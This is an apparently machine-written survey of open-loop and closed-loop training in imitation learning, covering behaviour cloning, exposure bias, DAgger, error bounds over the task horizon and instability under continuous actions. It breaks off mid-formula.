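# Open-loop and closed-loop training of models that imitate human behaviour

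## Training on recordings and training on the model's own rollouts

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a task from recordings of an *expert*, either a human or another program, doing it. The recordings may show a person driving, guiding a robot arm or writing. The computer learns a *policy*, a rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning. Each recorded situation is an input, the expert's action in it is the *target*, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the targets. Park and Levine (2026) write in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that large-scale robot control relies mainly on this method, and Chitta, Packer and colleagues call it the dominant approach for self-driving vehicles in *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*.

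Suppose a policy has learned to drive in this way from many hours of good driving. The drivers kept to the middle of the lane, so almost every recorded image shows the road from there. On one bend the policy steers slightly wrong, and the car ends up a little closer to the kerb than any recorded car. No recording shows the road from that position or how a driver gets back to the middle from it. The next steering command is therefore more likely to be wrong too, and another error can take the car even closer to the kerb.

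The car's run is a *rollout*: a sequence that comes from running the model step by step on inputs that its own earlier outputs have shaped. *Covariate shift* is the difference between the inputs of training and the inputs met in use, here between views from the middle of the lane and views from beside the kerb. *Compounding error* is the growth of error over a rollout because one mistake makes later mistakes likelier or larger. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, write the loss in training and the loss in use in almost the same form:

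$$L_{\text{training}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{t}_{\text{expert}}}[\ell(\pi,s)] \qquad L_{\text{use}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{t}_{\pi}}[\ell(\pi,s)]$$

Here *ℓ(π, s)* is the penalty for the policy *π* departing from the expert in situation *s*, and *T* is the *horizon*, the number of steps in the task. The sums differ only in the distribution *d* of situations, which the expert's behaviour produces on the left and the policy's own behaviour produces on the right. A test on recordings held back from training estimates the left-hand sum, which can be very low even when the right-hand sum is large.

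Arora and colleagues wrote these sums with language models in mind. In text, the situation is the passage so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next situation is the passage with that token added. Language models commonly learn by *teacher forcing*, in which they are trained to predict each token of a real document from the true tokens before it. With a suitable choice of loss, this is behaviour cloning, and generating text is a rollout. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called the mismatch *exposure bias*, because training exposes the model only to true histories, but during generation it has to continue its own.

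If a model gets each token wrong with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) use this example in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to set out the standard criticism of next-token predictors. The formula needs only the error rate on true histories, because it gives the chance of ever leaving the correct sequence. Covariate shift arises later, when the model has to continue from a passage that already contains a mistake, and the formula doesn't show whether the model then recovers or gets worse.

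### Shortcuts and drift

A policy can also fail because it learned the wrong rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its examples include a classifier that recognised cows by the grass around them, and a pneumonia detector that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its prediction. Testing on more images from the same sources would not have exposed either rule, because the cues are as reliable in those images as in the training data.

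For a model that acts, *shortcut learning* means relying on a cue that predicts the target in the recordings but fails once the model's own actions produce the cue. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. A driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so a model can predict the recordings nearly perfectly by repeating the last action. When the model drives the car, a single mistaken touch of the brake then leads it to predict braking again.

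The car near the kerb fails because its inputs changed, though its rule may have been the best one available for every recorded situation. The braking car's rule is bad even on the recorded road. In practice each fault makes the other worse, because a shortcut produces the first wrong actions, which carry the policy into unfamiliar situations where the cue is even less reliable. Spencer and colleagues treat even the braking example as covariate shift made worse by feedback. They dispute an earlier diagnosis that the model had mistaken what causes braking, arguing that behaviour cloning would find the right rule with unlimited, varied data and a flexible enough model.

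The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, as Bachmann and Nagarajan show for text. If a model predicts well from true histories and makes mistakes only while generating, a program that checks its output and backtracks could correct them. Teacher forcing can cause a deeper problem, because it reveals the earlier part of the answer while training the model to predict the later part. Where copying from the revealed part is enough, the model may never learn the early decision on which the answer depends, and checking cannot supply a plan the model doesn't have. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how the two problems combine. The model gets the unlearned decision wrong during generation, and exposure bias can then turn that one mistake into a series of mistakes.

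### Three meanings of "open loop" and "closed loop"

The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from control theory. An open-loop controller follows a fixed sequence of actions, while a closed-loop controller chooses later actions based on what it observes along the way. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the example of a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. An open-loop planner has to compare "enter, then left" with "enter, then right". A closed-loop planner can consider "enter, then take whichever is open", which may make the short route worth trying. Researchers who study imitation use the terms for three different things.

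In *open-loop training*, every input comes from the recordings, regardless of what the model would have done, while in *closed-loop training* some or all inputs come from the model's own rollouts.

Evaluation can also be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test compares the model's outputs with what the expert did on held-out recordings, while a closed-loop test lets the model act and looks at what happens. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is an open-loop measure, and Arora and colleagues criticize it for capturing the average error per step but not how errors accumulate. For cars, *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that closed-loop testing on real roads is the most realistic option but is unsafe, so most of it is done in simulation.

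The remaining use of the terms concerns execution. Many robot policies predict an *action chunk*, several future actions at once, and carry out some or all of it before taking in a new observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems act for as long as half a second to a second without a new observation. The time between these observations is the *replanning interval*. In *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking* (2025), "closed loop" means replanning after every action, and "open loop" typically means carrying out eight of sixteen predicted actions before replanning, which takes about a quarter of a second at 30 actions a second. A longer interval keeps successive actions consistent but makes the robot slower to react.

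Confusing these meanings leads to wrong conclusions. Park and Levine report that "open-loop is often better than closed-loop", but they specify in a footnote that "open-loop" refers only to action chunking. In two of their simulated tasks, policies that executed 25 actions at a time worked, while policies that replanned after each action failed almost completely. Every policy in that comparison learned by behaviour cloning, so the result concerns how often to replan and gives no reason to avoid training on rollouts.

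### Where the inputs and the learning signal come from

Most training methods can be classified by where their inputs come from and what signal they use to evaluate the model's output. The inputs may be recordings, deliberately perturbed recordings, or rollouts. The signal may be the recorded future (what the expert did next on that occasion), a new answer from the expert, a reward, or a discriminator, which is a second network that learns to distinguish the model's behaviour from the expert's.

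| Inputs | Learning signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Recorded future | Behaviour cloning of steering; teacher forcing of text |
| Recordings | Reward | Offline reinforcement learning, which favours logged actions that turned out well |
| Perturbed recordings | Recorded future, adjusted | A road image shifted sideways, with steering that leads back to the driver's path |
| Perturbed recordings | Expert asked afresh | A jolt to the steering during recording, followed by the driver's correction |
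| Rollouts | Recorded future | Scheduled sampling, which feeds a text model some of its own words and still asks for the next word of the original |
| Rollouts | Expert asked afresh | DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in the situations that the policy reached |
| Rollouts | Reward | A generated summary, scored by its overlap with a human one |
| Rollouts | Discriminator | A simulated driver, rewarded when the second network takes its driving for a human's |

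Sources define closed-loop training differently. Chitta and colleagues include perturbed demonstrations in it, while *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* discusses altered training data under open-loop training, as a partial remedy for the shift. The narrower definition is useful because it separates perturbations that an engineer chooses in advance from the errors that the policy itself makes in a rollout.

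Each learning signal has its own weakness when a policy trains on its own rollouts. The recorded future is already available, but it shows what the driver did in a different situation. If the recorded driver turned left at a junction and the policy has gone straight on, the training target is still a left turn, even though the car has already passed the junction. Ranzato and colleagues raise the same objection for text, where the original's next word may not fit what the model has written. An expert can instead give new answers that fit the rollout, but Spencer and colleagues describe how hard this is for a person, who must supply split-second controls for a vehicle that does not respond to them. A reward doesn't require an expert, but it can provide very little information about which action was at fault. In the experiments of Ranzato and colleagues, the score arrived only at the end of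 a sentence of perhaps 10 to 30 words, each from a vocabulary of about 10,000, so they started from a model already trained with teacher forcing.

Some methods combine recorded targets with targets set by rule. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. When the original openpilot model drives in closed loop, so that its outputs affect its later inputs, its planned motion decays toward a stop. To correct this, the method runs five rounds of training. In each round, the current policy drives through scenes reconstructed from recordings, and the method keeps the situations the policy reached before its first infraction (in one set of scenes, those within 4 metres of the logged path). Training then starts again from the original model on everything gathered so far. Some targets come from the recordings, but where the car lags with nothing to yield to, a rule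 sets the target to restore the speed of the human driver or of traffic going the same way.

Training on rollouts also requires a way to produce the model's next input after each action. For text this is trivial, because the next input is the passage with one more token. A model that steers a car from camera images needs new images from wherever its errors have taken the car. Chitta and colleagues sort driving methods by how they obtain these images; the sources include real-world driving, simulators, generative video and learned world models. The computation needed for rendering and the gap between simulated and real scenes are major practical reasons why open-loop training persists.

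### ALVINN

The recovery problem appeared early in learned driving. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau described a version that had learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images and drove at half a metre a second along a 400-metre path through the campus woods. He warned that a network learning from a human driver would need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

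The next version learned from a human driver while he drove. A driver who keeps to the centre never shows how to recover from drifting off it, so Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, generated the missing examples. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, showing the road as it would look with the van up to 1.25 metres to either side and pointing up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, the program calculated the steering that would take the van to the point the driver had been heading for, a fixed distance ahead. About five minutes of human driving at 4 miles an hour was enough to train a network that then steered at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau's later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, uses only sideways shifts, seven to each side in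 steps of 0.25 metres. Neither paper compares the result with a network trained without the extra images, so how much those images helped is unknown.

ALVINN also learned a shortcut. On a poorly defined dirt road, the network drove well with a ditch on its right but swerved from side to side in the other direction, with the ditch on its left. Pomerleau inspected its internal units and found that it was steering largely by the ditch. The shifted images could hardly have prevented this, because shifting an image sideways moves the ditch along with the road. The 1988 network could have learned a related shortcut. One of its inputs indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and the network had to output whether it was lighter or darker in the current one. Early in training, Pomerleau set that input at random so that the network would not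 simply copy it to the output.

### Kinds of evidence

Proofs are one of four kinds of evidence for claims about when rollouts help. A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases nobody has built, and can establish that a method must fail somewhere or that no method could do better. One common assumption is that the expert's policy is among those the learner can represent, which is hard to check when the expert is a human driver. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) acknowledge that the assumptions in existing theory are often too coarse to explain what practitioners see.

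Controlled experiments can identify causes. Zeng and colleagues kept the policy architecture, training procedure and evaluation fixed and changed only whether the demonstrating expert's actions depended on the past. Park and Levine built a simulator that produces up to 200,000 steps of scripted demonstrations per second, so they could rule out a shortage of data as the cause of a failure. However, scripted demonstrations are artificial, and they support conclusions about human demonstrations only to the extent that the two share the relevant properties.

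Benchmark comparisons run many methods on the same tasks with the same scoring. This makes them good for ranking methods but less useful for explaining why one does better, since the methods usually differ in several ways at once. The tasks may also not produce the problem that the methods are meant to fix. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning solved the benchmarks then common in imitation research, so those benchmarks could not show whether a more sophisticated method reduces compounding error.

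Tests of complete cars and robots show whether a method works with real sensors, delays and surroundings. But they are expensive and hard to repeat exactly, and they make it hard to tell the possible causes of a failure apart. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late, and the missed grasp looks the same in each case.

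## Proofs about discrete actions: how errors grow with the length of a task

The gap between a policy's error rate on recordings and its mistakes in use can widen as the task gets longer. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a limit on this gap. The proof is easiest to follow when the policy chooses from a short list of actions, such as left, right and straight on, because each action then either matches the expert's or is a mistake.

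### The quadratic bound

Suppose that a policy makes mistakes at an average rate of *ε* per step in the situations that the expert reaches. The task has *T* steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Until its first mistake, the policy takes the expert's actions and therefore meets the expert's situations. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given step is thus at most *εT*, the sum of the error rates over the whole task. After a mistake, the policy may be in situations that *ε* does not describe, so the proof has to allow for an extra cost of 1 at every later step. Each of the *T* steps then adds at most *εT* to the expected cost, which gives

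$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where *J* is the expected total cost, $\hat{\pi}$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert.

For example, a policy might have a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, and then get every later action wrong. The chance that its action at step *t* is wrong is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and the expected number of mistakes is the sum of these chances over all steps.

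| Steps | Expected mistakes if they do not spread | Expected mistakes if the policy stays lost | *εT*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

Lengthening the task from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the lost policy's mistakes by about 70. The growth then slows, because a policy can't make more than 1,000 mistakes in 1,000 steps. At that length, *εT*² is too large to be a useful upper bound.

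Mistakes can grow in proportion to *εT*² even when the policy can recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from sequence prediction where this happens while *ε* is small. The paper's formula fits a chain of yes/no outputs in which one error reverses all later outputs until another error reverses them back. With an error rate of 1%, such a chain is expected to have about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

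### DAgger and recoverability

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect the examples that the expert's recordings lack. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and note the situations that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on everything.
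5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions during the runs, because a poor first policy may spend its time in situations that a better one would never reach. The expert's share of the actions must shrink toward zero over the rounds.

DAgger's guarantee depends on training each new policy on the data from all rounds so far. In online learning theory, always choosing the option that would have done best so far is a "no-regret" strategy for suitable losses, meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. In DAgger, the loss in each round is measured on the situations that the current policy produced. If the average loss is low, at least one of the policies must do well in the situations it produces itself, a guarantee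 that behaviour cloning lacks.

To turn this into a guarantee about cost, suppose that the policy takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over for the rest of the task. Let *μ* be the largest extra cost that can result. Ross and colleagues compare runs in which the policy hands over to the expert at successively later steps. Moving the handover one step later adds at most *μ*, and adds it only if the policy makes a mistake at that step. Over *T* steps, with a number of rounds roughly proportional to *μT* and enough runs in each, DAgger finds a policy with

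$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu T \varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here *ε_N* is the lowest average loss that any single policy in the class could reach on the situations from all *N* rounds, and *O*(1) is a constant that does not grow with *T*.

A task is *recoverable* if *μ* is small. A good driver whose car has drifted half a metre can return to the middle of the lane within a few steps, however long the road is. But if the car goes into a ditch at the first step, even the best driver can't recover in the remaining steps, so *μ* is about as large as *T* and *μTε_N* again grows with the square of the horizon. With a loss of 1% and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most about 3 when *μ* is 3 and about 100 when *μ* is 100. DAgger teaches the policy what the expert would do after a mistake, which helps little when the expert couldn't recover either.

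The policy in the earlier example may have stayed lost only because no recording showed it the way back, in which case a few answers from the expert would fix the problem. Or it may have done something irreversible.

The two error rates in the bounds also differ. Behaviour cloning's *ε* covers only the situations the expert encounters, while *ε_N* covers those encountered by every policy that DAgger tried. A model too small to handle all of them may have a much larger *ε_N* than *ε*.

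### Counting runs with a mistake

Foster and colleagues showed that comparing the two bounds directly is misleading. The bound for behaviour cloning grows with the square of the horizon, while the bound for DAgger grows only linearly on recoverable tasks. However, the quadratic bound is stated in terms of a given error rate. It doesn't specify how large that rate can be after training on a certain number of recordings, or what pattern the errors follow.

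Suppose a model can represent a million policies, including the expert's, and the expert is deterministic (it always takes the same action in the same situation). Training on 1,000 recorded runs of the expert keeps only the policies that match every recorded action. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in more than 2% of runs has less than a 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ chance (about two in a billion) of matching all 1,000. With a million candidates, the chance that training keeps any such policy is below 0.2%. Any policy that training keeps therefore almost certainly matches the expert from beginning to end in at least 98% of runs, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000.

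The older analysis arrived at a quadratic penalty by combining two worst cases that cannot occur together. A surviving policy can have an error rate of 2% per step only if all its mistakes fall in the same 2% of runs, where it gets every step wrong. If its mistakes are spread over many runs, its error rate per step must be far lower. The expert's runs and the policy's own are identical up to the first disagreement, so the proof can use either and avoids the penalty for covariate shift.

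Real networks give probabilities to actions and seldom match a whole dataset exactly. Foster and colleagues therefore analyse behaviour cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, the usual loss for language models, which charges the model log(1/*p*) when it gave the recorded action a probability of *p*. Adding up logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a product:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}=\log\frac{1}{\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

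The product is the probability that the policy would choose the entire recorded sequence of actions in the recorded situations. How the world responds to each action is the same for every policy, so it drops out of the comparison. Training step by step with this loss thus amounts to finding the policy under which the complete recorded runs are most likely. With *n* recorded runs from a deterministic expert, the reward that the learned policy loses relative to the expert is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, at most

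$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *R* is the largest total reward in a run and |Π| is the number of policies that the model can represent.

The horizon can still come in through either of these. If the reward is 1 for solving a problem and 0 otherwise, *R* is 1 for any length of solution. If every step can earn up to 1, *R* equals *T*. The size of the policy class depends on whether the model uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If it has separate parameters for each step, with *K* possible rules at each, there are *Kᵀ* policies, and the logarithm of that number grows with *T*. For tasks in which every step can earn up to 1, the guarantees are as follows, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic terms:

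| Method | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss | *T* log\|Π\| / *n* | *T*² log *K* / *n* |
| DAgger with logarithmic loss | *μT* log\|Π\| / *n* | *μT* log *K* / *n* |

DAgger's clear advantage is in the right-hand column, and Foster and colleagues note that virtually all practical work on imitation belongs in the left.

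An expert whose actions are partly random is harder to imitate. The lost reward then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded runs, so halving it can take four times as many. This square-root term grows with the effect of the expert's random choices on the reward. It is zero for a driver who picks at random between two equally good routes, and large for one whose choices sometimes turn out much better or worse than average. In the worst case, with up to 1 reward per step, the number of runs needed again grows with *T*², including for online methods. It grows in proportion to *T* if no single action can change the expected outcome by much.

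Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on deterministic experts, using the same architecture for expert and imitator so that the imitator could represent the expert. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and in the Atari game BeamRider, and scaled the rewards to keep the total comparable. For a given number of runs, the loss relative to the expert hardly changed with the horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Longer runs contain more recorded steps, which may explain the improvement.

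In their text experiment, small transformers learned to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. These models, by contrast, did worse as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights also grew with length. That measure is only a rough proxy for complexity, so the result is compatible with the theory but does little to confirm it.

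### What asking the expert can add

Foster and colleagues also proved that questioning the expert online cannot improve on their guarantee in general. For any number of runs *n* and any horizon *T*, they constructed a task with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, online or offline, loses at least a constant times *T*/*n* on average. The task is easily recoverable, since one wrong action loses at most 1.

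A simple case shows how this can happen. In one out of every *n* runs on average, the learner starts in a rare situation and stays there for all *T* steps, and the two candidate policies differ only in that situation. After *n* runs, there is about a 37% chance that the learner has never seen the situation and has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it errs at all *T* steps in one run out of *n*. Letting the learner ask the expert about every situation in its own runs would not have helped, because those runs reach the rare situation no more often than the expert's do.

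The result rules out an improvement that holds for every policy class, but Foster and colleagues construct several cases where interaction helps. In one, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, while the correct response to any first action is simple. Offline learning must capture the complicated rule, but DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to correct it at the second step. In another, the expert reports how much worse each action would be than its own, which lets the learner ignore complicated choices that make no difference. In a third, one situation reveals which policy the expert is following. The expert never enters that situation, so neither offline learning nor DAgger makes use of it, but a learner that deliberately explores can. Foster and colleagues call the first and third cases somewhat contrived.

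*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) finds a more general advantage for asking the expert online by counting labelled steps. Foster and colleagues count runs, but a person who labels a run of 1,000 steps has to make 1,000 decisions. Li and Zhang's method, Stagger, runs the current policy, picks one situation at random from the run, asks the expert about that situation alone and updates the policy. If the expert is deterministic and the model can represent it, Stagger has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning as long as an online answer costs less than *R*/*μ* times as much as one recorded step. If a run can earn at most 1,000 (*R*) and a mistake can lose at most 5 (*μ*), an online answer could cost up to 200 times as much.

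In four simulated movement tasks, Stagger matched or beat behaviour cloning on several with half as many labels, although the gains were smaller on the easier ones. These comparisons count only the expert's labels and ignore how much the policy has to be run, which is reasonable in a simulator but much less so for a car on a public road.

Li and Zhang also describe a task where combining recordings and questions works better than using either alone. An expert walks along the edge of a cliff and occasionally steps onto a safe slope beside it. A wrong action on the edge is fatal, while a wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, and a walker who knows the way can return from there. The expert never enters the rest area, so behaviour cloning never learns how to leave it. A learner that relies only on questions keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned to walk along the edge. A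 learner that starts with recordings of the edge and then asks a few questions about the rest area solves the task with much less labelling effort.

### When the model cannot represent the expert

The favourable results for behaviour cloning so far have assumed *realizability*, meaning that the expert's policy is among those the model can represent. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens when this assumption fails, which is called *misspecification*. They measure the distance between the learned model's sequences and the expert's, and compare it with the distance for the best policy the model can represent.

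With the logarithmic loss, the learned model's squared distance can be about *T* times that of the best model, even with unlimited data and perfect training. For sequences of 100 tokens, training may therefore produce a model with a squared distance of roughly 0.1 when the best model's is 0.001. The result can be even worse in extreme cases. If a model is almost perfect on 99.9% of sequences but gives a probability of zero to one token in the rest, its loss is infinite, so training selects another model that may be mediocre on all sequences.

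The recordings contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an offline method whose error stays within a constant factor of the best possible, for any horizon. The method must compare candidate policies with one another on whole sequences, which is impractical for large models. They also prove that no method that adds up separate losses for each step can avoid the factor of *T* in general. For a simple class of text models, they show that any efficient algorithm faces severe limits, under a standard assumption from cryptography.

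Misspecification therefore restores a penalty for long tasks, but training on rollouts doesn't necessarily remove it. The barrier for step-by-step losses also applies to some online methods, including one by Ross and Bagnell that trains a separate policy for each step on the situations that the earlier policies reach. The proof uses a rather special case, in which the best model's error is exponentially small and the steps share no parameters. It isn't known how often the barrier matters in practice.

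Rohatgi and colleagues require the learner to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Earning as much reward as the expert is an easier goal, and for this goal interaction provably helps. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, assume that the model can represent the expert's *value function*, the total reward to expect after a given action if the expert then takes over. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, a driver may follow a complicated habit when choosing between two equally good lanes, but the value function can assign both lanes the same number.

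Their algorithm, OVI, has no access to the rewards. It runs the learner, queries the expert for actions in the situations reached, and searches for a policy that would do almost as well as the expert under every value function the model can represent. The true value function is one of these, so the policy must also do well under the actual rewards. Viano and colleagues also prove that no offline method can achieve this in general under the same assumption.

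The number of questions needed for the guarantee can grow with the fifth power of the horizon. In the paper's experiments, however, OVI did better than behaviour cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method with only ten rounds of questions. Its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

Inverse reinforcement learning, another approach, infers a reward from the recordings and trains the policy to maximize it, without further input from the expert. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) shows that this approach can avoid compounding errors even when the policy class does not contain the expert's policy. This holds if, for every reward the method considers, policies in the class can come close to the best available improvement in the situations the expert encounters.

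Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested realizability directly in language models in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They created an expert by further training a model with rewards, then had the original model imitate it, so the student could represent the expert by construction. On arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, training on the expert's recorded answers brought the student up to the expert's level. *On-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the expert gives them, was neither more accurate nor faster.

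When the recorded solutions came from outside the student's model family, for instance from a much stronger model, training on them left the student well short of that standard. This comparison did not include on-policy distillation from the stronger model, so it shows that the offline method failed but not that the online method would have succeeded. Zhang and colleagues argue for the online method by proving that offline learning can fail even when a whole answer is treated as a single action, which removes compounding error. A strong expert may almost never write the kind of solution that a small student could learn, so the recordings contain hardly any. If the student writes such a solution itself, the expert's probabilities can still show that it is better than the student's other attempts.

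### When the expert makes mistakes

Realizability is not enough if the recordings contain errors that the learner should not copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose actions are sometimes corrupted by random noise. The learner has to do as well as the expert would without the noise. If each action has a 5% chance of being corrupted, only about one recording in 170 gets through 100 steps without an error. Most of the others show what happened after an error, so they contain little about the later stages of a correct run.

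In the worst case, the number of recordings needed therefore grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the learner knows exactly what kind of noise to expect. Online learning avoids this because the learner's own run doesn't have to include the expert's errors. The learner can reach step 100 without following a corrupted action, and the advice it asks for there is as reliable as it was at step 1. The number of runs needed then grows at most with the square of the horizon.

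Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to add 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. With an expert that made no errors, most methods worked and behaviour cloning learned fastest. They then gave the expert a 20% chance of an error at each token and corrupted everything after its first error. Behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions, while the method suggested by the theory reached perfect accuracy. The main difference is that the student in this method always writes its most probable token during rollouts, while standard distillation picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Training on rollouts was not enough by itself, because the result depended on how they were produced. The noise was unusually destructive, so the experiment is better evidence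 for the mechanism than for the effect of ordinary human slips.

### Large networks and human recordings

Zhang and colleagues could ensure realizability only by building the expert from the student's own base model, which is impossible when the expert is human. A person may react to things the recording leaves out, and then no policy that sees only the recorded inputs can match the person's behaviour. Misspecification is therefore the safer assumption for human data, but it is also the case where the theory is least definite about what to do.

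The bounds are too loose to use as numerical predictions for large models. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2¹⁶ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ policies. For that many policies, the formula of Foster and colleagues requires nearly 90 billion recorded runs to guarantee that the learned policy will not lose the entire reward. Networks learn from far fewer, so something other than the number of possible policies must explain their success, such as a tendency of training to find simple rules first. That tendency could also favour a shortcut. When several policies fit the recordings equally well, the bounds hold even for the worst of them but do not predict which one a network will learn.

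DAgger's guarantees assume that the answers come from the same policy as the recordings. A person may choose differently when labelling a video of somebody else's driving than when driving, and Li and Zhang acknowledge such inconsistencies as a practical problem.

Finally, the argument that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty depends on runs in which the policy matches the expert exactly. A well-trained policy can do this for a whole run when it only has to choose between left and right. But a network that outputs a steering angle will almost always be off by a fraction of a degree at the first step, and in some systems such small errors grow exponentially.

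## Proofs about continuous actions: when small errors grow exponentially

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a simple case to show why counting mistakes fails for continuous actions, such as steering angles and joint torques. A learner sees the correct action, a single number, in *n* situations, and the action changes gradually from one situation to the next. The learner can then predict the action in new situations to within about 1/*n*, or about 0.001 with a thousand examples. But in the worst case the prediction never exactly equals the expert's action, so counting mistakes would give this policy an error rate of 100%. A useful analysis has to account for how the system responds to small deviations.

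### Amplification and damping

Suppose an error puts a robot's hand 1 mm from where the expert would have put it. In one system the deviation grows by 10% per step, and in another it shrinks by 10%. The table shows the deviation in each system if the policy makes no further errors, and if it adds another 1 mm of error at every step.

| Steps | Growing system, one error | Growing system, an error at every step | Damped system, one error | Damped system, an error at every step |
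|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 mm | 16 mm | 0.35 mm | 6.5 mm |
| 50 | 117 mm | 1.2 m | 0.005 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 100 | 14 m | 138 m | under 0.0001 mm | 10 mm |

After 50 steps in the growing system, a single error is about 117 times its original size. Halving the policy's errors would halve every entry, but in the growing system about seven more steps would undo that gain. In the damped system, the deviation never exceeds 10 mm, however long the task.

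A trailer can behave in either way. When a car pulls it forward, a small angle between car and trailer shrinks by itself, but when the car reverses, the angle grows unless the driver steers to correct it.

Control theory calls a system *exponentially stable* if the effects of disturbances die out at least as fast as in the following formula, which compares two runs with states *x* and *x′* and actions *u* and *u′*:

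$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

The factor *ρ* is below 1, so the effect of each past difference shrinks at every step. The constant *C* is at least 1 and allows a deviation to grow for a while before it dies out. A system is stable without feedback if the formula holds for actions fixed in advance, as with the trailer going forward. It is stable under the expert if the formula holds when the expert is steering and *u* is added to the expert's action.

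### A stable system, a stable expert and an unstable imitator

Simchowitz and colleagues study tasks that look easy. The system is exponentially stable both without feedback and when the expert controls it. The expert is deterministic, and its action depends only on the current state and changes smoothly with it. The learner has *n* recordings but doesn't know how the system responds to actions. The learner must produce a "simple" policy, which also acts on the current state alone and varies smoothly with it. The policy may add random noise if the noise has the same distribution in every state.

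For a certain family of such tasks, some method can reduce the error on the expert's recordings to about *ε_n*, which shrinks as *n* grows. But for every method that produces simple policies, the family contains a task on which the expected extra cost in use is at least

$$c\,\min\!\left(1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right)$$

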